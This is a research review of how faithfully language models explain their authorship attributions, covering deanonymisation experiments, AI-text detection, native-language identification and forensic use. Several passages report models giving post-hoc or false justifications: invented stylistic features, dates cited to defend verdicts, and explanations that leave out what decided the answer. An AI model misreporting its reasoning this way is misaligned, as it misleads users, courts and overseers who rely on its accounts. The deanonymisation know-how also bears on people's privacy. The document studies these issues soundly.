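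Piper writes that the models' justifications were often "absolute nonsense". Claude justified its answer about the film review by saying that effective altruists (members of a movement for evidence-based charity) famously love the film, which Piper doubts. OpenAI's ChatGPT, which also recognised the application essay, said its author would clearly go on to work as an explainer of complex policy. The essay contained a better clue, a description of a policy debate, and Piper says Claude may have used it.

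Piper suspects that models pick up tiny habits of prose and make up the explanations afterwards. Both examples look like reasoning backwards from a name. Someone who didn't already have Piper in mind would be unlikely to connect a teenager's essay with a career in policy journalism. But we can't tell from the examples which habits led the models to the name, or whether the models could have listed them if Piper had asked differently.

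woodruffw, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, had a similar experience. Opus 4.7 correctly attributed a post by woodruffw and several by friends, but its reasons seemed implausible. mtlynch, another commenter there, posted part of an explanation. It cites an analogy in the passage and connects it with the writer's past as a software engineer. A model can only make that connection once it has a candidate in mind. The reason may still be faithful, since comparing a candidate with the text is a sensible way to decide, but it doesn't explain how the candidate came up.

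Users of the forum LessWrong call this ability "truesight" and disagreed about how mysterious it is. Stevens (2026), in *Claude knows who you are*, reports that Opus 4.7 reliably recognised the author of two new paragraphs on a subject Stevens had hardly ever written about online, and attributes this purely to style. The model also tended to insist, wrongly, that it could not do the task. *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7* finds most of the ability easy to understand. The model had learned from its training data that the writer was Finnish, had competed in mathematics and posted on LessWrong, and the test texts hinted at much of this. An explanation that cited topic and background could therefore be roughly faithful. Other users had mixed results, and one with four successes and four failures thought that topic explained the successes better than style.

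These reports show that a model can name the author of a text it can't have memorised. They can't be used to estimate a success rate, because people are more likely to post about a surprising success than a failure. They are also weak evidence about the explanations, because few writers know their own punctuation habits well enough to judge a claim about their style, although they can spot a false statement about their lives.

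Readers of Piper's article suggested other causes that an explanation could leave out. One reader at first got names from a list of writers in their saved preferences. After the reader deleted the list, Claude kept naming Piper. The list had worked like a planted clue, which the reader discovered by comparing it with the guesses. Another reader suggested that Piper's habit of giving new models this test had made "Kelsey Piper" a good guess in itself. That might explain why, when given messages by a friend of Piper's who had almost no public writing, Claude named Piper and another of the friend's friends. Piper thinks that friends pick up each other's style. A model could give the same stylistic reasons whichever explanation is right.

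### Observations, quotations and a deciding factor

Desai and colleagues tested five models on 18,677 texts, all either private or newer than the models' training data. Most were confidential reviews of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2020. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55.5% of these, Opus 5.5 for 48.8%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only open model, for 5.4%. The models had no web access or list of candidates.

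The prompt required the model to explain its answer in a fixed form. The model first had to list observations about the text. For each feature it observed, it had to name the author the feature pointed to, rate its strength as low, medium or high, quote the text exactly, and explain the link to that author. It then had to weigh the evidence in prose, identify the deciding factor or factors, and give a name and a confidence. The strengths and deciding factors make these explanations easier to test than the ones Zhang and Salle collected, because they indicate which features should matter most.

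Fable 5.2 correctly identified who wrote a signed review in a scientific journal. It gave the deciding factor as the combination of the reviewer's description of their own field, a specialist's reading of a long-running debate, and British spelling with "faintly non-native syntax". According to its explanation, only a few specialists fit the debate, and the spelling and phrasing rule out most of those. Fable gave the name a confidence of only 27%, but it tends to understate its confidence. On public texts, 87% of the answers to which it gave 25% or more were right.

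Anyone who reads the review can check the first two reasons, but the third is weaker. British spelling makes an American writer less likely, but it is standard in many countries and many people learn it as part of English as a second language. "Faintly non-native" doesn't specify a first language, an error or a construction, so nobody could check a learner corpus to see how common the feature is. Together, the two traits would fit many European researchers. Whether they rule out most of the remaining specialists depends on who those specialists are.

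Such claims were fairly common. When GPT-6.1 Sol sorted the contents of explanations for 5,000 conference reviews into 77 topics, one topic was the reviewer's linguistic background.

### Do different models give the same reasons?

Desai and colleagues measured agreement between explanations on a companion task. The models had to judge whether a person or an AI came up with a text's ideas, and whether a person or an AI wrote its prose. They explained their answers in the same format. Opus 5.5 then compared explanations of about 2,850 documents by three models (itself, GPT-6.1 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon), two at a time, and matched the points that both made. The overlap between two explanations is

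overlap = 2 × shared points ÷ (2 × shared points + points only in the first + points only in the second)

If two explanations share six points and each has two others, the overlap is 12 ÷ 16 = 0.75. The same formula gives the overlap between their deciding factors. The table shows the range over the three pairs of models.

| What the two models share | Judging prose | Judging ideas |
|---|---|---|
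| The verdict | 0.96–0.97 | 0.97–0.98 |
| The evidence cited | 0.74–0.81 | 0.85–0.92 |
| The interpretation of shared evidence | 0.84–0.88 | 0.63–0.76 |
| The deciding evidence | 0.63–0.68 | 0.54–0.64 |

The overlap in evidence suggests that the features are in the texts. It is much weaker evidence that the models used them, since all three could be repeating familiar descriptions of AI writing. The comparison also depends on Opus 5.5, which matched its own explanations with those of the other models. Two human annotators mostly accepted its matches, but they checked only 32 and 24 documents and saw its decisions before making their own.

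The models agreed less on which evidence was decisive, but still much more than they would by chance. If two models made the same eight points and each picked two at random as decisive, the average overlap would be 0.25. Disagreement doesn't prove that either model misreported what it relied on, since two models could give the same evidence different weights.

Comparing one model's explanations across repeated runs would be more informative. Fable 5.2 named the right Reddit user in all five runs for 310 of 1,240 comments. If the factor it called decisive kept changing while the name stayed the same, readers would have good reason to doubt that the factor determined the answer. Desai and colleagues report how stable the names were, but not how stable the reasons were.

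A third task, naming the company whose AI wrote a passage, gives better evidence that the models' explanations depend on the text. Opus 5.5 attributed 88% of the texts by Kimi K2 to Claude, and nearly all of those by the later Kimi K3. It found far more of Claude's traits in K3's texts, including dry wit and endings that return to the opening. Its explanations for the two sets would have been alike if it had simply recited Claude's known habits whenever it answered "Claude". A separate analysis of word frequencies and punctuation also found K3 unusually close to Claude.

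The K2 explanations are less satisfactory, because they cite little that distinguishes Claude from other models. Desai and colleagues suggest that a model in this position doesn't recognise the true source and falls back on a company it knows. If so, the explanation omits the main cause of the answer, though a careful reader might notice that the stated evidence is weak. GPT-6.1 Sol did worse. It named OpenAI or Anthropic for 93% of all texts, and it cited the habits it described as typical of GPT more often when explaining its answers for other companies' texts than for GPT's own.

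### True facts in support of wrong names

Explanations of authorship often include claims about the world, such as who works on a subject. Desai and colleagues had Argon search the web for evidence on each such claim in explanations by Opus 5.5, Argon, Sol and DeepSeek. Of the 5,414 claims it could assess, Argon found support for 95.9% and evidence against 161 (3.0%). That is impressive compared with Piper's anecdotes, although Argon was checking some of its own claims.

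The check covers only a small part of what the explanations contain. The researchers drew the claims for this check from 20,000 explanations with 107,645 observations, in which Argon found 8,448 claims about outside facts, or about eight per hundred observations. Most observations described the review or speculated about its author. The 95.9% figure therefore does not measure whether the explanations are right that a reviewer's syntax is non-native, or that a phrase is typical of the person named.

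An explanation can also cite accurate facts and support a wrong answer. None of these four models named the right reviewer for more than 49% of the conference reviews, so most of their explanations must have accompanied answers that didn't name the right reviewer.

The reasons the model gives partly predict this. Fable 5.2 was less often right when its explanation discussed the form and layout of a review (a correlation of −0.36), and more often right when it discussed technical reasoning or references to earlier work. Every review has a form and a layout, so a model that finds nothing distinctive can always mention them. The explanations may partly reflect how much evidence the model had, but reviews with more technical content may also be easier to attribute.

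### Does writing the reasons first improve the answer?

Desai and colleagues found that asking a model for its reasons before its decision sometimes improved the decision, which should not happen if the model writes its reasons only to justify a decision it has already made. They gave GPT-6.1 Sol about 5,500 documents with four versions of the prompt for the human-or-AI task. When the prompt only defined the terms, Sol judged the source of the ideas correctly in 84.2% of texts where an AI had written up or edited a person's ideas. When the prompt also asked for structured reasoning, the figure rose to 94.8%.

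Some of this gain could come from Sol being more cautious about attributing ideas to AI. Across all the documents, the share of human ideas that it wrongly attributed to AI fell from 11.3% to 3.4%, while the share of AI ideas it correctly identified fell only slightly, from 97.9% to 96.8%. Still, asking for reasons clearly changed the answers, so the reasoning had some effect on them.

The benefit did not extend to style, where Sol's accuracy on who wrote the prose was 88.8% without structured reasoning and 88.5% with it. Judging whether an idea came from a person or an AI may take several steps, which written reasoning can help with, but recognising a kind of prose may not. This experiment therefore offers little support for the view that the written reasons produce the answer in stylistic attribution.

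A comparison on naming authors supports the same conclusion. Fable 5.2 was asked who wrote each of 500 public reviews and 500 Reddit comments, once with a bare question and once with the full explanation format.

| Texts | Prompt | Names given | Right names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public reviews | bare question | 294 | 128 |
| Public reviews | full explanation | 442 | 134 |
| Reddit comments | bare question | 296 | 157 |
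| Reddit comments | full explanation | 480 | 181 |

The longer prompt produced many more names but only a few more correct ones. It also included an instruction to give a best answer even when the model was unsure, which probably accounts for most of the extra guesses. The explanation format added at most 1.2 percentage points of accuracy on the reviews and 4.8 on the comments.

Fable could reason before its visible reply under both prompts, so the comparison shows that the written explanation added little, but it doesn't measure how much the reasoning mattered. A model may settle on a name during that earlier reasoning and then write a list of observations that appears to lead up to it. The order of the reply is therefore poor evidence that the observations came first.

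### Changing the dates

In 9.5% of its explanations of texts with human ideas and human prose, Opus 5.5 cited a date as evidence that the text was older than AI writing tools. This argument is reasonable and easy to test. Desai and colleagues took 190 documents that mentioned a year, changed every year to 2026 and asked the models again. They also ran the unchanged documents twice to see how many verdicts would change without any edits.

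| Model | Ideas: years changed | Ideas: same text again | Prose: years changed | Prose: same text again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 30 | 11 | 22 | 15 |

The numbers show how many of 190 verdicts changed. For the first three models, new dates made no more difference than running the same text again. DeepSeek changed 29 verdicts on ideas from "human" to "AI" when the years were changed to 2026, which shows that the test can detect an influence.

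Opus had cited a date in only some of the 190 documents. They came from a sample with 229 fully human texts, so if the 9.5% rate held there, Opus made the argument for about 22 of them. Across all 190 documents, only two of its verdicts on ideas and one on prose changed to "AI", so for nearly all of those 22 texts, the date can't have been necessary to the verdict.

Some of the explanations may still be faithful, because a date could add some support without being necessary, as the calque did in the invented essay about Madrid. The result is consistent with an explanation that rated the date as weak evidence, but not with one that called it decisive. The models also estimated the AI's share of the text, from 0 to 1, and that estimate could have changed without crossing the threshold of 0.5. A better test would compare those estimates separately for weak, medium and strong date arguments.

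Opus's mistakes suggest that it sometimes cited dates to defend a verdict. For AI-written texts based on human ideas, its accuracy on prose was 80.3% overall but 35.4% when it argued from a date. Opus probably mistook the prose for human first and then found a date that fitted. If the dates had misled it, changing them should have corrected a good number of verdicts, but only one of its verdicts on prose changed to "AI".

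### Recognising a writer

The best predictor of whether a model could name an author was how familiar it rated the author's name, which the explanation format didn't cover. Desai and colleagues gave models only a person's name or username and asked them to rate its familiarity from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for none of the conference reviews by people it rated 0 and for 76% of those by people it rated 3. For Reddit accounts, Opus 5.5's ratings predicted identification better than the number of posts did. Given one account that Opus had identified and one that it hadn't, choosing between them by rating was right 89% of the time, compared with 78% for choosing by number of posts.

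The explanations, however, describe the text's style and content. Whether "I recognise this writer" competes with those reasons depends on how familiarity affects the answer. For two candidates, A and B, Bayes' rule gives

P(A | text) ÷ P(B | text) = [P(text | A) ÷ P(text | B)] × [P(A) ÷ P(B)]

Familiarity can affect the first ratio, because a model can tell that a text suits a writer only if it has learned how that person writes. Recognition is therefore compatible with the stated reasons. Similarly, people recognise a friend on the telephone by pitch and accent, but only because they know the friend's voice. When Fable 5.2 attributed a new story to the novelist Joyce Carol Oates, it cited sentences without subjects and menacing speech without quotation marks, which are evidence for Oates only to someone who knows how she writes.

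Familiarity can also affect the second ratio, by making a model more likely to name people it has often read about. Suppose a text is four times as probable from a little-known writer, A, as from a famous one, B, but the model is ten times as likely to name B as A before reading the text. The ratio is 4 × 1/10 = 0.4, which is below 1, so the model names B. Its explanation might then list B's habits and omit familiarity, even though the style favoured A and familiarity decided the answer.

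Most of the evidence suggests that familiarity with an author does more than bring a name to mind. In one experiment, Opus 5.5 failed to identify 219 of the 385 Reddit accounts it rated familiar, so the text must also have mattered. Opus also wrote imitations of these users, given only their usernames and the forum's name, and then tried to attribute the imitations. It named the target of at least one imitation for 45% of the familiar accounts it had identified from real comments, but for only 4% of the familiar accounts it had failed to identify. Its successes therefore seem to depend on stored information about what these people write and how they write it, and an explanation could report some of that information.

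Topic alone was usually not enough to identify a reviewer either. Opus named the reviewer 2.0% of the time when given the title and abstract of the reviewed paper, compared with 28.4% when it read the whole review. Topic was much more useful for identifying who wrote a research paper. In a set of 34 papers, the title and abstract were enough for a correct name in 53% of cases, and the full text in 76%. An explanation of a paper's authorship that cited only its phrasing would therefore probably leave out much of the evidence.

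For very familiar writers, though, a model may find the name at once and then give a long list of observations that mostly justify it afterward. Raising Fable's reasoning effort from lowest to highest hardly changed its accuracy on the Reddit users most familiar to it (88% and 89%). On slightly familiar users, accuracy rose from 8% to 38%, although this group had only 19 accounts. Desai and colleagues compare the improvement to recalling a rare fact. The extra reasoning may therefore have helped Fable recall the user rather than weigh the evidence.

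Argon rewrote each text to make its author's style less identifiable, which gives another indication of when wording mattered. Of 34 stories by authors Opus rated very familiar, it correctly attributed 32 before the rewriting and an average of 27.5 afterwards. Opus apparently didn't need the original wording for most of those answers, unless Argon left much of the style in place. On private peer reviews, Opus's accuracy fell from 41% to about 16%. Opus's stylistic reasons are therefore more believable when it names a peer reviewer than when it names a famous novelist.

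A more direct test of the explanation that cited "faintly non-native syntax" would be to change the review's British spelling to American and smooth its awkward phrasing, leaving the rest alone. If Fable really used those features to rule out most of the remaining specialists, it should become less confident and name some of the others in repeated runs.

Fable could also have recognised the reviewer first and then called the prose non-native because of information or assumptions about the person's background. To check this, the experimenter could show Fable only the sentences it had called non-native, mixed with equally awkward ones by native speakers, and ask which writers had learned English as a second language. If Fable could not tell the two groups apart, it probably based the non-native label on the reviewer's name.

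## Systems built so that the reasons determine the answer

A designer can also limit what a system's answer can depend on. If the part that chooses "Spanish" never receives the word "Madrid", that word cannot be an unstated reason for the choice. Attempts to tie answers to reasons range from an instruction in the prompt to formulas that a reader can check by hand.

### Telling the model which features to use

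The simplest approach is to tell the model which features to reason from. Huang, Chen and Shu (2024) did this in *Can Large Language Models Identify Authorship?* and called it linguistically informed prompting. Their prompt told the model to disregard topic and reason from features such as phrasal verbs, modal verbs, punctuation, rare words, humour, sarcasm and misspellings. They gave GPT-4 Turbo a blog post and samples of writing by ten candidate authors. It picked the right author for 11 of 30 posts when simply asked, and for 26 when given the list of features. On emails, the improvement was smaller, from 22 to 27 out of 30.

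The instruction changed the answers, but they could still depend on anything in the text, because the model read all of it. In one example, the same person had written two film reviews. With the bare prompt, GPT-4 answered that different people wrote them, and gave as its reason that one was about a horror film and the other about a teen comedy (it also mixed up which was which). With the list of features, it correctly answered that one person wrote both.

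The reasons GPT-4 then gave look like the prompt's list with the blanks filled in. Some are good, such as the asides in brackets that both reviews contain. But GPT-4 also cited "occasional ellipses", and neither review has any. It cited "might" and "should" as shared modal verbs, but "might" appears only in one review and "should" only in the other. As examples of typographical errors and informal language, it gave "pretty original idea" and "pretty well developed", which contain no typographical errors.

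Huang and colleagues made word clouds of the explanations and took the prominence of words like "humor" and "sarcasm" as a sign that the model based its decisions on linguistic features. But both words were in the prompt, so the model would probably have used them whatever it based its decisions on. The researchers acknowledge that the decision process remains a black box. The experiments with planted signatures later showed that content can easily override an instruction to ignore it.

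In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026), software measures features such as words per sentence and the number of distinct words and punctuation marks, and GPT-4.1 uses the values to judge whether two news articles have the same author. With 500 earlier articles by a target author for comparison, this method reached an F1 score of 0.827, against 0.681 when GPT-4.1 compared the styles without measurements. With only a few articles to compare, GPT-4.1 repeatedly judged two articles to be very different in style, even when both were formal news reports.

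A model can't invent a word count that software has supplied, but it can still draw a bad conclusion from it. The number of distinct words, for example, depends heavily on an article's length. The model also decides how to weigh the values, and its account of the weighing may be unfaithful. The sample prompt contains only the values, so an experimenter could test that account more easily than usual, for instance by changing the average sentence length in the prompt without rewriting any sentences.

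Zhang and Zhang also had the system identify which features revealed an author's identity, and then rewrote the articles to change them. F1 fell from 0.827 to 0.561, compared with 0.762 after an ordinary paraphrase. This is close to the missing experiment of removing exactly the features a model named, and it suggests that the system's account was at least partly right. But F1 may have fallen further simply because the guided rewriting changed more of the text. A fairer comparison would have used equally specific advice about features the system had not named.

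### Separate analysts and a judge

Uluslu and colleagues built a system in which the model that makes the decision doesn't see the essay. They borrowed the idea from forensic linguists, who often mark all the unusual features of a text before interpreting any of them. One copy of a language model lists errors of syntax, another lists errors of spelling and vocabulary, and a third looks for odd idioms and literal translations. Each copy quotes the errors it finds and explains them briefly. The prompts leave out the purpose, which is to identify the writer's first language. A fourth copy, the judge, receives only these reports and chooses among French, German, Italian and Spanish.

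For the invented essay about Madrid, the judge should see "estudent", "my father is engineer" and "being on the risk", but not the name of the city.

The researchers tested the system with the same planted signatures and stereotypes as before. The table gives its macro-F1 scores.

| Text added to the essay | TOEFL4: Llama 70B | TOEFL4: Kimi K2 | Write & Improve: Llama 70B | Write & Improve: Kimi K2 |
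|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7 | 67.9 | 62.2 | 56.4 |
| Supporting signature | 74.6 | 65.7 | 65.6 | 57.7 |
| Supporting stereotype | 74.0 | 66.3 | 71.6 | 57.2 |
| Misleading signature | 73.2 | 65.6 | 62.6 | 54.3 |
| Misleading stereotype | 73.1 | 63.5 | 58.3 | 52.1 |

On TOEFL4, misleading stereotypes lowered Llama 70B's score by only 0.6 points, less than the standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs on the unmodified essays. The same stereotypes had lowered its score from 96.5 to 31.0 when it read the essays directly.

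Uluslu and colleagues write that the judge has no direct access to the essay, but the judge's prompt, as printed, has slots for both the text and the reports. The judge presumably saw only the reports, because the misleading stereotypes would probably have done much more damage if it had also seen the essay. Anyone who reuses the prompt should check that the essay is left out, since the design depends on the judge not seeing it.

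The researchers also ran the system with one analyst at a time. With only the idiom reports, the judge scored 70.9, almost as high as with all three. It scored 62.8 with only the syntax reports and 55.5 with only the vocabulary reports. Uluslu and colleagues suggest that literal translations often disturb word order too, so the idiom analyst picks up some of the same evidence as the syntax analyst. They also suspect that the idiom analyst's prompt was too loose.

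The analyst may give the judge the answer in its report. The idiom prompt calls for literal translations, which always have a source language, and it forbids cultural analysis but not naming that language. If the analyst writes that "being on the risk" is a literal translation from Spanish, it has already made the attribution, with access to the whole essay, and the judge only has to repeat it. Uluslu and colleagues don't report how often this happened, but searching the reports for language names would show it.

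### What the judge's answer depends on

If the judge sees only the reports, it can't use anything the analysts left out. A place name that no report mentions can influence the answer only by changing what the analysts write. This is a stronger guarantee than any prompt can give, but the reasons can still be flawed in several ways.

The reports may be false, because an analyst can call correct English an error, as GPT-4 did with the article in "the European Union". The idiom prompt seems to encourage one such mistake, because it gives "heavy rain" as an example of a wrong expression and "strong rain" as the right one. If the judge relied on such an entry, the reason would be faithful but unsound.

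The reports may also pass content to the judge. On Write & Improve, Llama 70B scored 71.6 with supporting stereotypes added to the essays and 58.3 with misleading ones, so the added sentence must still have decided the answer for a fair number of essays. Quotations are one likely route. The idiom analyst looks for figurative expressions, so it might quote the planted French remark that there is nothing "a fresh baguette and a good protest can't fix", and the judge would then see the word "baguette". Masking nouns in the quotations would help, but it would also hide misspelled nouns like "estudent".

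Finally, the judge may receive a list of twenty errors and rely on only two, and its written explanation need not identify which two. Faithfulness therefore still has to be tested, but on the list rather than the essay. This is easier, because an experimenter can delete the entry for "estudent" and ask the judge again without making the writer look more proficient or changing anything else in the essay. Uluslu and colleagues did not try this, but it would take little work to add to their experiment.

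### Is the lower score more realistic?

With this protection, Llama 70B scored 22.8 points lower on unmodified TOEFL4 essays and 27.7 points lower on Write & Improve. Uluslu and colleagues consider the lower scores more realistic, because names and cultural references in the essays may inflate the higher ones.

The masked essays are good evidence against this. Masking had removed mentions of school systems and national dishes, yet the small Llama 8B scored 89.2% on TOEFL4 after training. The linguistic evidence in TOEFL4 is therefore enough for almost 90% accuracy, well above 73.7%, at least for a model trained to use it.

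A better explanation for much of the loss is that all three analysts look only for errors. They are therefore unlikely to report that a German speaker often writes "there is", or that the writer never uses a particular phrase. GPT-4o lost little accuracy when experts corrected the errors in Write & Improve essays, so a lot of the evidence must come from features other than errors.

The lower score is a realistic estimate of how often the system is right when it has to base its answer on errors that someone could check. Adding an analyst to count correct but unusual writing habits, preferably with software, might recover some of the lost accuracy without letting the judge see the essay.

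### A readable score with a neural correction

In a linear classifier, the reasons determine the answer because the score is their sum. In *Residualized Similarity for Faithfully Explainable Authorship Verification*, Zeng, Alipoormolabashi and colleagues (2025) tried to keep that kind of transparency while using a neural network to improve accuracy. Their task is authorship verification, or deciding whether two texts have the same author.

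A program called Gram2vec first measures more than 600 features of each text, such as how often it uses particular function words, punctuation marks or pairs of word classes. It expresses each frequency as a number of standard deviations above or below the average for the dataset. The cosine similarity of the two lists of numbers, *s*, lies between −1 and 1. The researchers then train a neural network to predict the error in *s*:

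residual = y − s

where *y* is 1 if the texts have the same author and −1 if they don't. For a new pair of texts, the system adds the network's prediction to the readable score:

final score = s + predicted residual

If the final score is above a chosen threshold, the answer is "same author".

Zeng and colleagues tested the method on Reddit comments, Amazon reviews, fan fiction and comments from the Russian site Pikabu, with 50,000 training pairs and 10,000 test pairs from each. The table gives the area under the curve, the probability that a random same-author pair scores higher than a random different-author pair. Guessing would give 0.5. LUAR is a neural network designed to recognise authors, and the researchers also used it to predict the residual.

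| Texts | Gram2vec alone | LUAR alone | Gram2vec with LUAR's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Amazon | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Fan fiction | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Pikabu | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

Using only readable features costs about 0.2 on the English texts, and the correction recovers most of it. The question is how much of the final decision a reader can still follow. Zeng and colleagues measure this with what they call interpretability confidence. For a "same author" answer, it is

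(1 + s) ÷ (1 + s + |predicted residual|)

and for "different authors", 1 − *s* replaces 1 + *s*. The average on Reddit was 0.65, which sounds as if the readable features accounted for about two-thirds of a typical decision.

The interpretability confidence can overstate how much the readable features determined the answer. In one of the paper's examples, two passages of fan fiction by the same author had a readable similarity of 0.20. The network added 0.82, which brought the score to 1.02, above the threshold of 0.5. The system correctly answered "same author", but the readable features alone would have given the opposite answer. The interpretability confidence was still 0.59 (1.20 ÷ 2.02).

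This happens because the formula measures the readable contribution from −1, so a similarity of 0 already counts as 1. If the features were useless and always gave a similarity of 0, and the network added 0.6, the answer would be "same author" entirely because of the network. The formula would still give 1 ÷ 1.6, or about 0.63, which is close to the Reddit average.

In another example, the passages had different authors. The readable similarity was 0.09 and the network's correction added 0.29, so the final score of 0.38 stayed below the threshold. The readable features alone would have given the same answer, and the correction moved the score toward the opposite one. The confidence was 0.76. It would be more informative to report the readable similarity, the correction, and whether the answer would have been the same without the correction.

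Zeng and colleagues reply that the readable features remain useful even when the network reverses the answer, because they contributed to the final score. Anyone can verify that the two passages by the same author both use the passive voice unusually often and contain no commas. But these habits can't explain why a similarity that was too low became high enough. Alshomary, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) also object, in *IXAM*, that the correction has no immediate explanation. Their tool has GPT-4o describe the style shared by authors whom a neural network places close together. They warn that these descriptions are plausible but may not be faithful, so using them to explain the correction would bring back the original problem.

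For the passages by different authors, Zeng and colleagues list the features whose values differ most, but cosine similarity depends on the sum of the products of the values. The word "further" comes first, with values of −0.1 and 5.3, but their product is only −0.53, which contributes less to the sum than any of the other four features listed. Punctuation followed by a determiner comes third, with values of 3.4 and −0.4 and a product of −1.36. A list ordered by these products would describe the calculation more faithfully.

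### What forensic work requires

*The Idea of Progress in Forensic Authorship Analysis* (Grant, 2022) begins with a case from 2004. The police told Grant, a forensic linguist, that they would have to release a terrorism suspect within forty hours unless they could prove that the suspect had written a certain document. Grant now believes that the analysis was compromised before it began. Forensic scientists have since paid more attention to this kind of bias, to validation, and to the logic of presenting evidence of identity.

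The multi-agent system protects best against bias. Its analysts write their reports without access to the candidate languages or the judge's decision, whereas a directly prompted model is given the candidates, the essay and any misleading clue together. The protection is incomplete if an analyst's report includes a guess at the writer's language.

Validation means testing a method on cases with known answers, which Grant stresses must resemble the case at hand as closely as possible. None of the experiments above would validate a system for threatening letters, because they used exam essays, practice essays, news articles and online writing. Length matters too. Grant cites German police figures from 2002 to 2005 in which criminal texts averaged 248 words and most had fewer than 200. The Write & Improve essays are about that short, and Llama 70B's multi-agent score on them was 62.2. The people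 who wrote those essays also had no reason to disguise their style.

A method that works for one group can fail badly for another. Mikros (2025), in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, cites a 2023 study in which one AI detector labelled nearly 98% of TOEFL essays by Chinese students as machine-written, although the detectors tested rarely mislabelled native speakers' writing. Mikros recommends validating methods on the same genre as the disputed text and reporting error rates for different groups of writers. When American federal judges decide whether to admit expert evidence, they consider the method's known or potential error rate, whether it can be tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, what standards control its use, and how widely experts accept it.

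A court could combine a likelihood ratio with the other evidence in a case. The multi-agent system outputs only the name of a language, but a ratio could be calculated from validation results. Suppose it outputs "Spanish" for 80% of essays by Spanish speakers and 25% of essays by Italian speakers (invented figures). That output is then 80 ÷ 25 = 3.2 times as likely for an essay by a Spanish speaker as for one by an Italian speaker. For residualized similarity, an analyst could compare how common a given score is among same-author and different-author pairs. Prefix scoring produces a ratio directly, though that ratio also needs validation. None of these ratios depends on the reasons being right. Even a system with an excellent record could produce false reasons, so the reasons need a separate check.

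Grant also wants features that an expert can explain in court. Otherwise, the court has to trust a black box much as it might trust an expert's mere authority, and good validation only partly solves this. How well a party can challenge the reasons depends on the design:

- With linguistically informed prompting, an opposing expert can refute every reason, but the answer may have rested on something else.
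- With the multi-agent system, the expert can strike out false entries and have the judge decide again from the rest.
- With residualized similarity, the expert can recount the commas and recalculate the readable score exactly, but can't question the correction in the same way. When the correction reverses the answer, the part that nobody can explain is the part that decided the case.

Grant considers authorship verification hardest when there is only one known text, because the analyst has to assume that this text represents how its author normally writes. Zeng and colleagues' experiments compare exactly two texts, so their system relies on this assumption for every pair.

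Native-language identification is less likely to reach a court. According to Grant, most jurisdictions never admit this kind of profiling as evidence, and investigators use it as intelligence to help find a suspect. The multi-agent system's itemised errors suit that purpose well, because each one is short enough for a linguist to check before anyone acts on it. Grant also questions the idea of a single native language, since many people grow up with several.

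### ChatGPT's reasons in a court filing

People have nevertheless offered a model's stylistic reasons to a court. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a man asked a federal court in California to overturn an arbitrator's decision in his dispute with the video game company Valve. He argued that the arbitrator had relied on AI to write the decision. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, reprints the relevant parts of the filings.

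LaPaglia's better argument was about content. The decision contained claims that, according to the filing, neither side had presented, including one that the children's game Roblox had succeeded with horror elements. A law clerk then asked ChatGPT whether a human or an AI had written the paragraph about Roblox. ChatGPT answered that the paragraph's awkward phrasing, redundancy, incoherence and overgeneralisations suggested AI. Valve objected that this was the only evidence and that it concerned one paragraph of a 27-page decision. In December 2025, the judge dismissed the case because the amount in dispute was too small for a federal court, and did not rule on the claim about AI.

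The four features are weak reasons for attributing the paragraph to AI. A tired arbitrator can write awkward, repetitive prose without AI. Mikros cites research showing that AI-generated text tends to be more grammatically standard than human writing, so awkward phrasing might point towards a human author. The quoted argument also includes no error rate for ChatGPT's verdicts, and we can't tell from the clerk's question whether the verdict depended on the style or on the odd claim about Roblox.

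The clerk could have checked both points in an afternoon. One test would be to remove the claim about horror elements, keep the phrasing and ask ChatGPT again. Another would be to give it paragraphs from decisions the same arbitrator wrote before such tools existed. If ChatGPT attributed those to AI too, for the same four reasons, its opinion of the Roblox paragraph would be worthless as evidence.
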